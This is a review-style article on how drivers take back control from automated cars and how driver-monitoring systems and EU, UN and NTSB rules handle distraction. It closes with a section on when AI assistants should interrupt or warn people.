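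A visual signal alone is a poor takeover request because a driver looking at a phone can miss it. Sound and vibration reach drivers wherever they are looking. Drivers responded to each 1.41 seconds faster than to a visual signal alone, though the evidence for each comes from no more than five studies.

These averages leave out the most dangerous cases, in which the driver never responded and so had no takeover time to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish how much time is safe, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

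### Why more time makes drivers slower

Drivers take longer to respond when the car gives them more time, because people rarely act as fast as they can unless they need to. A driver with ten seconds can look in the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking control. Zhang and colleagues explain the effect as a difference between a driver's ability to take over quickly and their motivation to do so.

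The effect of longer time budgets on takeover time seems to level off. In one study from the 2026 review, average takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Part of the increase may come from how researchers measure takeover times, because an experiment that ends in a collision after seven seconds cannot record the time of a driver who would have needed eight.

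A short average takeover time is therefore a bad design target, since a carmaker could achieve it by giving drivers less warning. The slowest drivers' times matter more. In another study in the review, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for response times, about 8% of them would have taken more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so some of these drivers could have responded faster.

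Liang and colleagues' review lists 11 studies that recommended time budgets, mostly between 5 and 15 seconds. The reviewers calculate from ten of them that the recommended budget exceeded the takeover time by an average of six seconds. But eight of the 11 studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, or an even longer one. The recommendations are better read as minimums, because they don't show where extra time stops helping.

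### Takeovers on real roads

Real cars have produced shorter takeover times than simulators. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall mean was 1.14 seconds. These drivers may well have been watching the road, so a driver absorbed in a film could take longer to respond.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on ordinary journeys. They analysed 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane or behind the same vehicle. The drivers were using supervised automation, so they were supposed to be watching. Many took over without being asked.

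Wang and Zhou found that the danger can grow even after a driver starts to brake or steer. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system switched off. But if the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at switch-off, the danger often increased. They measured this danger by *time to collision*, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. In 78.5% of 2,031 such cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

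A car keeps closing on the one ahead until it has braked enough, so this does not show that the drivers took over badly. It does mean that a car should not turn off its emergency braking as soon as the driver touches a pedal. A driver who has just looked up from a phone would probably take longer than these drivers to stop closing on the car ahead, but large studies of such takeovers on real roads are lacking. Wang and Zhou describe the existing road and test-track experiments with takeover requests as small and scripted.

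### Predicting whether a driver is ready

A car that could predict a driver's takeover time could ask the driver to take over earlier when the driver was likely to be slow. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes an early model that used 18 variables from Zhang and colleagues' dataset, including age, the type of request and the urgency of the situation. The model was trained on the average takeover time in each experimental condition. It could predict that people holding phones would be slower as a group, but its training data had no examples of how one driver's takeover time varies from minute to minute.

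Later systems also use signals from the driver. A camera can show whether the driver is watching the road and, if not, when they last looked at it. Sensors in the wheel and pedals can show whether the driver's hands and feet are in position. Heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, may show stress or drowsiness. Sensors that monitor the car's surroundings add information about traffic and the type of hazard.

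Gaze is the most obvious signal, but it is uncertain whether gaze tracking is ready for use in cars. The 2026 review describes visual attention as "consistently validated" in its text, but its table of signals classes the same evidence as "emerging" and notes that poor light or an obstructed view of the face can disrupt the cameras. Even perfect gaze data would show only that the driver had looked at the road. Models that estimate which objects a driver has noticed could add to this, but they still make many errors.

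*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) measured drivers' bodily responses and brain activity as well as their driving. Thirty-eight people used a simulator in which the car signalled them to take over because either a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed or stopped vehicle was blocking a lane. Before the signal, they either had no other task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory test.

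The type of hazard affected the takeover far more than the task did. The takeover, measured from the driver's first control input until the hazard was no longer in the way, lasted about 15.1 seconds with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds with the crash. The conversation and the memory test changed these times by less than a second, and neither effect was significant. Drivers also braked harder and varied their speed more with the pedestrian.

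However, the measured time starts when the driver first acts, so it leaves out the time taken to look up and decide what to do, which is when distraction is most likely to cause a delay. The measured time also depends on the hazard, because drivers can steer round a stationary car faster than they can respond to a person whose next step is uncertain. The paper labels the pedestrian as the first event and the crash as the second. If every driver met them in that order, practice may have helped with the crash. Drivers did not hold a device in either task, so the result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding about phones.

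The bodily signals were harder to interpret. Azimi and colleagues expected the extra tasks to increase signs of mental effort, but drivers had fewer skin-conductance responses during both tasks than when they had no extra task. They also rated the drives with the memory test as less demanding. Heart-rate variability did not differ significantly in the main analysis. The researchers suggest that waiting for something to go wrong may be tiring, or that drivers neglected the tasks and watched the road.

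A car would have trouble using such signals to predict how soon a driver could take over, because less sweating could mean either that the driver is relaxed or that they are absorbed in a conversation. Information about the hazard is more useful, and the car often already has it. Azimi and colleagues recommend earlier or more urgent requests for a moving pedestrian than for a stationary obstacle, although a pedestrian who steps out suddenly may leave no time for an earlier request.

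### Staged requests and better displays

Some takeover requests have two stages, a signal to prepare and then a signal to take control. Liang, Calvert and van Lint cite a study in which drivers were aware enough of the situation and satisfied with the takeover when the signals were seven seconds apart. When the gap was nine seconds, drivers paid more attention to their other task. An early signal can therefore fail if drivers treat it as permission to finish what they are doing.

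The first stage also has to be noticeable. In *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the smell of peppermint as an early cue. An experimenter released it either three seconds before the audible request or at the same time. Drivers reported noticing the smell in two of eight takeovers when it came early, and in eight of 13 when it came with the sound. Technical faults left 33 usable takeovers from 18 people, far too few to show which timing was better. Smell is also hard to use as a warning because it takes an unpredictable time to reach the driver and then lingers.

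A takeover request can also show drivers where the hazard is, which could save them from searching the whole scene. Zhang and colleagues found that these requests had almost no effect on average takeover time, but they point out that the requests might still improve the driving that follows. For example, a driver who knows that the obstacle is on the right might not brake any sooner but might choose the correct lane more often. A study that recorded only takeover time would miss that benefit.

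Head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen, show the request closer to the driver's view of the road. In the review of 51 studies, takeover times were 14.8% shorter with these displays. For a three-second takeover, that is about 0.4 seconds, or 16 metres of travel at 130 km/h. The display is less useful to a driver looking down at a phone, who first needs a sound or vibration as a prompt to look up.

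Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, propose changing the timing and the display to suit the situation. They ran two simulator studies. One, with 37 people, compared giving drivers 4, 8 and 12 seconds to take over, and the other, with 29 people, tested where to show the visual warning. They recommend more time and a head-up display for events without a hazard in complex surroundings, and less time and a display on the centre console for hazards in simple surroundings.

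These are design proposals drawn from comparisons between fixed settings. The second also needs caution, because a car that detects a hazard early has little reason to wait before telling the driver. Both studies measured reaction time until the driver pressed a button on the steering wheel, which a person can do before understanding the road ahead.

### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the rules for approving automated lane-keeping systems, a form of conditional automation used on motorways. It came into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the treaty record from the United Nations (2020). The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added rules on changing lanes, according to *UN R157* (2022) from the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

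While the system is on, it must "manage all situations including failures", according to the copy published by MarkLines, an automotive information service. It must also be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. As soon as it makes that request, it must suspend any built-in display that the driver is using for something other than driving. This would stop a film on the dashboard, but the driver could still be holding a phone, the kind of distraction that adds most to takeover time.

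Under the original 2020 text, the system can count a driver as available only if it has detected at least two different signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat or unfastens the seat belt.

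Checks for blinking and head movement can detect a driver who has fallen asleep, but they do not measure awareness of the road. A driver reading a message still blinks and moves their head, so the system counts them as available, even though they may know nothing about the traffic when the request to take over comes.

Under the 2020 text, the request must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds it must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include vibration. If a driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only after confirming that they are attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check is sensible because a driver can hold the wheel without being ready to drive.

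If the driver does not respond to the request, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*. Under the 2020 text, it slows down in its lane with the hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless there is a severe fault. At 130 km/h, it would cover 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 metres while stopping, a total of 524 metres. It can shorten this distance by slowing down during the wait. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. For an unexpected event, the request must come as soon as the system detects it.

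The regulation's ten seconds are therefore the minimum wait before the car starts to stop itself. In many simulator experiments, by contrast, the car crashes when the time budget runs out if the driver does nothing, so their results cannot be compared directly with the regulation's ten seconds.

The rules are still changing. The 2022 amendments added provisions on the minimum risk manoeuvre, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists further proposals from 2025. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems. Manufacturers have to check which regulation, and which version of it, applies to a particular car.

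### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

A fixed time budget is easy to test, and drivers can learn what to expect from it. Its weakness is that a driver with a phone in heavy traffic gets no more time than one who happens to be watching an empty road. An adaptive budget adds a buffer to the takeover time that the car predicts:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

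In a 2025 simulator experiment, Liang and colleagues looked for the right time buffer. Each of 57 drivers took over nine times at 100 km/h, always seven seconds before they would reach a crash site. Nobody hit it, but most would have liked more time. In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, felt less satisfied and worried more about an accident. The researchers propose a buffer of 6.35 seconds when the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds when it is longer.

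This rule can give less time to a driver predicted to be slower. A driver whose predicted takeover time is 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, but one predicted to need 3.1 seconds gets only 8.40.

The experiment cannot establish the researchers' further conclusion that a buffer of five to six seconds is best and that adding more brings little benefit. Every driver had a seven-second budget, so only those who took over within one or two seconds had a buffer of five or six. Those drivers may have done well because they were more skilled, or because the traffic was lighter. No buffer could be longer than seven seconds, so the effect of longer ones is unknown. In an earlier study that the paper cites, drivers offered buffers of three to six seconds most often preferred four.

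The adaptive budgets were closer than the fixed seven seconds to what drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13% lower. But the researchers had derived the buffers from the same drivers' preferences. Since most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done nearly as well. No driver experienced an adaptive budget, so the experiment provides no evidence that adapting the budget makes takeovers safer.

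The 2026 review suggests that results improve as drivers get more time to take over, then slowly get worse. Good evidence supports the improvement, but little supports the decline. The usual argument against giving everyone more time is that drivers may ignore an early request or treat it as a false alarm, but an experiment that the review cites on false alarms tested only four and seven seconds. In another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

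Some predictions of takeover time will be wrong. If the car overestimates it, the request comes a few seconds earlier than necessary, but if the car underestimates it, there may be a crash. Drivers also take longer when they are given more time, so a model trained on requests that gave them seven seconds would underestimate how long they take when given ten.

Prediction is therefore best used to lengthen a fixed minimum takeover time, never to shorten it. A car approaching mapped roadworks could ask the driver to take over earlier if they were holding a phone or had not looked up for several minutes. If the prediction was wrong, the driver would still have the minimum time. Liang and colleagues intend their adaptive time budgets for situations that are not time-critical, because a car that has only just detected a hazard has no extra time to give.

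In those cases, the car can gain time by slowing down. If it brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 130 km/h when it issues the request, it takes 9.5 seconds to cover the 253 metres to the crashed lorry, instead of seven at a steady speed. If the driver did nothing, the car would reach the lorry at about 62 km/h. Slowing down also reduces the distance it needs to stop. This gives every driver more time, and the car doesn't have to estimate how distracted they are.

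## Monitoring drivers who supervise automation

A driver using supervised automation may have to spot what the car has missed and step in without a takeover request. Few people can do this well for long, so carmakers have added cameras and other sensors that check whether the driver is watching.

### Why reliable automation is hard to supervise

Suppose one car makes a mistake every 10 km that its driver must correct, and another makes one every 5,000 km. Someone who commutes 50 km a day is reminded to watch the first car five times a day, but the second only once every 100 days. The better a system works, the less attention people pay to it, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. Human-factors researchers call this an irony of automation.

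More reliable automation can still be safer even when drivers miss a larger share of its mistakes. If one car makes a mistake every 10 km and its driver misses 1% of them, the driver misses one every 1,000 km. If a second car makes a mistake every 5,000 km and its driver misses 25%, that driver misses one every 20,000 km. The second car makes 500 times fewer mistakes, but its driver misses only 20 times fewer, so much of the expected safety gain is lost.

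The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites studies of real driving in which people used phones and other devices more, and looked away for longer, when supervising automation than when driving manually.

A recent simulator study is more reassuring, at least for short periods. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), 34 people wore eye-tracking glasses while driving a converted Peugeot in front of a 180° screen. The car switched several times between manual driving and conditional automation. Conditional automation normally lets drivers stop watching, but these drivers had no other task and were expected to stay focused on the drive. A tablet showed them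 the speed limit, upcoming hazards and how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

Drivers spent about 14% more time looking at the outside scene in automated mode than in manual mode, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.51). They looked at the tablet for about 1.6 times as long and at the speedometer for a third as long. The paper's discussion describes a gradual decline in attention to the road during automated driving, but the measured change in viewing time was not significant (p = 0.25).

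Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study on public roads in which drivers looked at the road 41% of the time with automation on and 75% of the time when driving manually. Drivers in that study had other things to do, which probably explains much of the difference. The automated periods in the simulator also lasted only a few minutes each. The results suggest that drivers don't stop watching the road as soon as the car takes over, but don't show whether they keep watching after an hour on an empty motorway.

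### Crashing into an obstacle in plain view

Even a driver who keeps watching may fail to act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on developing automated driving. On a test track, each sat at the wheel of a car that steered itself almost perfectly while following another car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told them to supervise the car and said they could steer or brake at any time.

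After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The driver behind then had about three seconds to respond, although the obstacle had also been visible earlier, from a bend 14 seconds away.

The car braked for the obstacle by itself in the first experiment, but not in the other two, which involved 76 drivers. These drivers got a reminder if they looked away too much, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel. One group had detailed written instructions and had already seen the car drift out of its lane. About a week earlier, another group had classroom training on what the car could not handle.

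The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle while looking at it, some with their hands on the wheel.

Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. At 70 km/h, a car covers about 58 metres in three seconds and needs 38 metres to stop with firm braking at 5 m/s². A driver who wanted to stop had about one second to start braking, and could easily lose it by waiting to see whether the car would brake. The drivers wrongly anticipated what their own car would do, which is a failure at Endsley's third level of situation awareness.

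The 28% is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads. Two staff members rode in the car, one as a backup safety driver, and participants had heard that the study was about their experience of "autonomous driving". Both may have encouraged participants to rely on the staff or the car to deal with the obstacle. Some may also have thought a rubbish bag was not worth swerving for. Nobody drove the route manually, so the experiments can't show how many drivers would have hit the same obstacles without automation.

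In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising automation first steered or braked later than manual drivers when a hazard developed, and with less time left before a collision. The researchers found only one isolated difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, and they suspect it was due to chance. The delay therefore seems to come mostly after the driver has looked.

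*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how they responded to an obstacle, and that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed. The study also had 76 drivers, probably the same ones, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Gaze shows that a driver is unready much more reliably than it shows that a driver is ready. A driver looking at their lap can't respond to a hazard ahead until they look up, but one looking at the road may not have noticed the hazard, as the models trained to estimate awareness showed, or may have noticed it and expect the car to deal with it. A camera would have classified all 21 drivers who crashed as attentive. Victor and colleagues therefore recommend that automation either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable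 that the driver must take an active part.

### From a camera image to a warning

A driver monitoring system usually has a simpler task than research systems that try to identify the object a driver is looking at. Engineers divide the driver's surroundings into zones, such as the windscreen, side windows, central touchscreen and footwells. Software estimates the driver's gaze direction from camera images and assigns it to a zone. A timer runs while the driver looks at any zone that does not count as the road, and the car warns the driver when the timer reaches its limit.

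In the two Ford cars that the NTSB investigated, the camera sat on top of the steering column, and only looking at the windscreen counted as looking at the road. If the driver had looked away for five seconds and was looking at the instrument display, a message appeared there, and a chime followed three seconds later if the driver still hadn't looked up. If the driver was looking anywhere else, the message and chime came together. After that the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally braked to 10 km/h or a complete stop.

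Any look at the windscreen lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. At 120 km/h, the car would travel 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

A stricter timer would catch more distracted drivers but also cause more false alarms. Suppose a driver looks down for too long once every ten hours, and the system falsely detects this once every two hours. Five out of six warnings would then be false, and many drivers would learn to ignore the warnings or turn them off. Gaze measurements are commonly off by several degrees, so the system can record a look at the bottom of the windscreen as a look at the instrument display. Designers can reduce these misclassifications by widening the zone that counts as the road, but the system will then miss some looks at the display.

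Other systems check for small forces on the steering wheel, which show that the driver is holding it but not where they are looking. These checks can also interfere with driving. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one driver describes forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching off the automation.

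### Two fatal crashes with hands-free driving

Both crashes in the NTSB's investigation involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a supervised automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, one of the Fords hit a stationary Honda at about 120 km/h, killing the Honda's driver. The car ahead of the Ford had just changed lanes to avoid the Honda, much as the lead car did on Victor and colleagues' test track. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash.

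The car's records show where the driver was looking in the last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Touchscreen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Touchscreen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Touchscreen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the touchscreen, probably for directions to a charging station. Each look at the road was long enough to reset the timer, so the system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

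The car had warned him 29 seconds and eight seconds before the crash. He presumably looked up after the second warning, since no further alert followed, but within three seconds he was looking at the touchscreen again. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This may be too high, because it includes the whole look that led to the first warning, most of which came before the 30 seconds began. Even without that part, he was looking away for at least a third of the time.

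On 3 March 2024, another Mach-E hit a stationary car in a work zone in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second stationary car. The Mach-E was travelling at about 116 km/h, where the limit was 72 km/h. The drivers of both stationary cars died. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and cannabis may have worsened her impairment. The system recorded her as looking at the windscreen for the last five seconds, but a picture saved by the driver-facing camera two seconds before the crash showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

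Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held between his eyes and the road. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time, because its camera captured his face but not the phone. A more accurate gaze estimate would not have solved this, because the phone and the road lay in the same direction.

The cars also depended on their drivers to handle this kind of hazard. Ford designed its cruise control not to slow at speeds above about 105 km/h for vehicles that its sensors had not detected moving, because false detections could cause sudden braking. Ford also did not expect the separate automatic emergency brakes to recognise a stationary vehicle with enough confidence at that speed at night. The owner's manual did not specifically mention either limitation. A driver who had seen BlueCruise slow smoothly for moving traffic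 would have had little reason to suspect that it might not stop for a parked car.

The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the drivers' failure to respond, but also criticises the design of the monitoring system. According to Newsday, Ford says BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. The system monitored both drivers, but its criteria for attention were too lax.

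### What the EU requires

Since 7 July 2026, all new cars in the European Union have had to include a system that warns distracted drivers. The requirement had applied to new models since 7 July 2024, the date given in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). The Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) requires the car to warn a driver who is looking down after at most 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after at most six seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Conditions that make monitoring difficult can add up to 1.5 seconds to either limit.

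At 50 km/h, a driver can look away for 3.5 seconds before a warning is due, and the car travels 49 metres in that time. At 49 km/h, the limit is six seconds, and the car can travel 82 metres. At 130 km/h, the limit is again 3.5 seconds, and the car travels 126 metres. Both limits are longer than the two seconds that a study for the European Commission identified as the most widely recognised threshold for a single glance.

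The time limits apply only to a zone that starts 30° below the driver's eye level. The zone excludes the windscreen and windows, a 10° margin around them, and anything more than 55° to either side. The margin should prevent many false alarms, since it is as large as many gaze-tracking errors. But the rule doesn't require a warning for a phone held in front of the windscreen, although manufacturers may extend the zone.

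The table compares the rule with the Ford system and with the tests that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) uses for its top safety ratings.

| | Ford system in the crashes | EU minimum | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long look away | 5 s | 3.5 s at 50 km/h or more, 6 s from 20 km/h | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Not required | 10 s in total within 30 s |
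| Look at the road that resets the timer | 0.2 s | Manufacturer decides, but more than 50 ms | 2 s, for repeated looks |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Not required | Must be detected |

The EU limits would probably not have produced a warning in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, and a two-second limit would not have either, because the driver's longest look away lasted only 1.6 seconds. A system that added up short looks away would have had a better chance. Whether Euro NCAP's version would have warned him again in time depends on whether he had looked at the road for two seconds after the previous alert, which the published data don't show.

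The car must show a visual warning together with a sound, a vibration or both. The driver can switch off the warnings or the whole system, but they come back on the next time the car starts. In the approval test, the driver normally has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, any of which could make the face harder to track. Manufacturers must therefore also document tests on a representative range of drivers.

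The EU rule may not apply when the driver is supervising automation. Its annexes let a car switch off the distraction warnings while it is steering and controlling its speed, if the automation has an "appropriate" monitoring system of its own. They set no time limits for that system. A car can therefore use different limits for manual driving and partial automation, although the NTSB describes the rule as covering both.

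Other countries may adopt similar requirements. In March 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on the EU's, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB published its report on 31 March 2026. The NTSB, which can recommend rules but not make them, had asked for one in 2020. NHTSA continued its research and presented early results in November 2025, but had not set a standard. The NTSB now recommends that NHTSA require monitoring in every new car with supervised automation. These systems would have to add up short glances away from the road, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to keep glances away as short as possible.

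### Whether warnings prevent crashes

Shorter looks away should help drivers see hazards sooner, but a fall in long glances does not by itself show that crashes fell. Victor and colleagues' reminders worked as intended, yet more than a quarter of the drivers still hit the obstacle. The experiments can't show whether the reminders prevented any crashes, because there was no comparable group without them. The only drivers who got no reminders were in the first experiment, where the car braked by itself.

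Crash records could provide better evidence if researchers compared the same model of car before and after a change to its monitoring software and accounted for how far people drove with the automation on. US records are poorly suited to this. Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving supervised automation, but they can report only the ones they learn about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an online forum. Ford's cars did not transmit whether their airbags had deployed. The NTSB concludes that the federal database probably misses some crashes.

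Europe is introducing distraction warnings gradually, so researchers can compare otherwise similar cars with and without them. They would need to know how many drivers switch the warnings off, because the most distracted drivers may also be the most likely to do so. Newer cars also tend to have better emergency braking, which could prevent crashes even if the distraction warnings did nothing.

### Cameras pointed at the driver

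A camera that watches the driver's face on every journey to check whether they are looking at the road could also reveal who was driving, whether they seemed tired or ill, and what they were doing. Insurers, employers and the police could find uses for such recordings, and many drivers would object to being watched even if nobody else saw the recordings.

The usual reply to privacy concerns about driver cameras is that the car can process the images itself and discard them. A monitoring system needs only the current gaze zone and how long the driver has been looking there to time a look away. The EU rule follows this approach by requiring the warning system to work without identifying anyone, keep only the data it needs, and operate in a "closed loop". The ban on identification covers only the warning system, so another feature in the same car could use the camera to recognise the driver,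 subject to data protection law.

A car that processes images on board may still send data elsewhere. Drivers had to agree to share data with Ford when they first activated BlueCruise, though they could later opt out and keep using it. One of Ford's data programmes recorded the car's location, speed and eyes-off-road alerts every second on eligible roads and sent them to the company. Even without images, these records show where someone drove and when the alerts occurred. Ford removes identifying details for its general analysis, but can still link records to an individual car for an investigation.

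Discarding every image would make some crashes harder to explain. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver appeared to be watching the road based on the gaze record alone, and investigators tested the phone position partly because of the one saved picture. A reasonable compromise is to overwrite images continuously and save a few seconds of them in the car only after a crash, with strict limits on who can retrieve them. The NTSB's proposed minimum for crash records is even less intrusive because it includes driver alerts and system faults but no pictures of the driver.

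## Deciding when an assistant should warn or interrupt

A distraction warning on a timer sounds when a driver has looked away for too long, even if the road ahead is empty. An assistant that also estimated what the driver had noticed could warn only about hazards the driver had missed, such as a cyclist. A kitchen robot that has moved the salt must also decide whether to tell the person, as must a program that has found a bug in someone's code. A message helps only if the person lacks the information and can still use it, and otherwise it distracts them without any benefit.

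### What a warning is worth

The usual way to make this decision goes back to work on email by Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that reads the message a person has open and estimates the probability that they want to schedule a meeting. The person either wants help or doesn't, and the program either offers it or stays silent, which makes four possible outcomes. LookOut gives each outcome a value and acts if acting has a higher expected value than doing nothing.

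The calculation for a warning is similar. Let $p$ be the probability that the person is unaware of the hazard, which is 1 minus the awareness estimate. Let $B$ be what a warning is worth to an unaware person, and $C$ what it costs someone who already knows. The assistant should speak if

$$pB > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a warning has a value of 20 when the person is unaware and −2 when it is redundant, the assistant should speak once the probability that the person is unaware exceeds 2/(20 + 2), or about 9%.

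The benefit of an alert depends on when the person would have found out without it. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) defines the value of an email alert as the loss avoided by reading the message sooner. If each minute of delay loses 0.5 units of value, an alert is worth 10 units to someone who would next check their email in 20 minutes, but only 1 to someone who would check in two. Similarly, a warning is worth little to a driver who is about to look up, or to one who can no longer avoid the crash.

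The cost depends on what the person is doing, which the assistant has to estimate. Horvitz and colleagues average over the possible states of attention $F_j$:

$$\text{expected cost of alerting} = \sum_j p(F_j)\,C(F_j)$$

Suppose there is a 70% chance that someone is concentrating and a 30% chance that they are browsing. If an interruption does 10 units of harm when they are concentrating and 1 unit when they are browsing, the expected harm is 7.3 units.

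In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible estimated the cost of interruptions by asking people how many dollars they would pay to avoid each kind. People watched videos of themselves at work and rated how costly an interruption would have been at each moment. Software then learned to predict these ratings from calendars, computer activity, sound and video. One of the models used five hours of one person's office work. Dollar amounts make it possible to compare a phone call with a silent pop-up, but what people say they would pay may differ from an interruption's effect on their work.

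LookOut can also ask what the person wants. A question is less annoying than unwanted help but slower than giving the right help immediately, so it suits cases where the program is unsure. Asking is of little use for hazards, because asking a driver whether they have seen a cyclist already warns them.

### When the awareness estimate is wrong

Under the full-awareness assumption, $p$ is always zero, so the assistant never has a reason to speak. Overestimating awareness has a milder form of the same effect. Suppose drivers have noticed 80% of a certain kind of hazard, but the assistant estimates 95%. Its estimate of $p$ is then 5%, which is below the threshold, so it stays silent. Over 100 such hazards, warnings would have produced a benefit of 400 for the 20 drivers who had missed the hazard and a loss of 160 for the other 80, so staying silent forgoes a net benefit of 240.

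The opposite error does less harm in this example. If drivers have noticed 95% of the hazards but the assistant estimates 80%, it gives 100 warnings with a total benefit of 100 and a total harm of 190, a net loss of 90.

Current awareness models are not accurate enough to justify silence if the threshold for warning is a 9% chance that the driver has missed the object. The error rates of the model trained on drivers' button presses imply that drivers had not reported noticing about 28% of the objects it labelled as noticed. If a needed warning has a benefit of 20 and a redundant one a penalty of 2, an assistant using these labels should warn about every object, even those labelled as noticed. The labels would affect the decision only if the penalty rose to nearly 8. A model that gave reliable probabilities would be more useful, because it could separate the objects a driver had almost certainly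 noticed from the doubtful ones.

### How false alarms add up

At the 9% threshold, ten out of 11 warnings are redundant. That threshold is calculated as if each warning had no effect on later ones, but people who get many redundant warnings become irritated and start to ignore them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. If irritation raises the harm of a redundant warning from 2 to 5, the threshold rises to 5/25, or 20%. If the person also ignores half of all warnings, the average benefit falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 5/15, or 33%.

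*Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) cites research in which developers often dismissed a programming assistant's suggestions without reading them when it offered them too readily. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) describes a two-month trial of an assistant that used feedback to delay its suggestions. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and the assistant made 75% fewer wasted calls to its language model.

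A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that the assistant gave more help. Developers had accepted 49 of every 1,000 code suggestions and dismissed 951. If the assistant showed 75% fewer suggestions at the higher acceptance rate, they would have accepted about 47 and dismissed about 200, which is still a clear improvement. Ignoring a code suggestion is fairly safe, so we can't use these figures to estimate how quickly drivers would stop responding to collision warnings.

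One remedy is to limit the number of interruptions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests AI agents that have an "interruption budget" for questions to the user. An agent that has used up its budget must continue without asking. Its score is its task reward minus a weighted penalty for using the user's attention. The penalty is larger for questions that are hard to answer or avoidable. A fixed budget makes sense for clarifying questions but would be dangerous for hazard warnings, since the most serious hazard might arise after the budget had run out.

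Assistants can also learn from people's reactions, but a dismissal is ambiguous. A cook who waves away a reminder while carrying a hot pan may want it a minute later. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) advises against treating every dismissal as a permanent preference, or every accepted suggestion as evidence that it helped.

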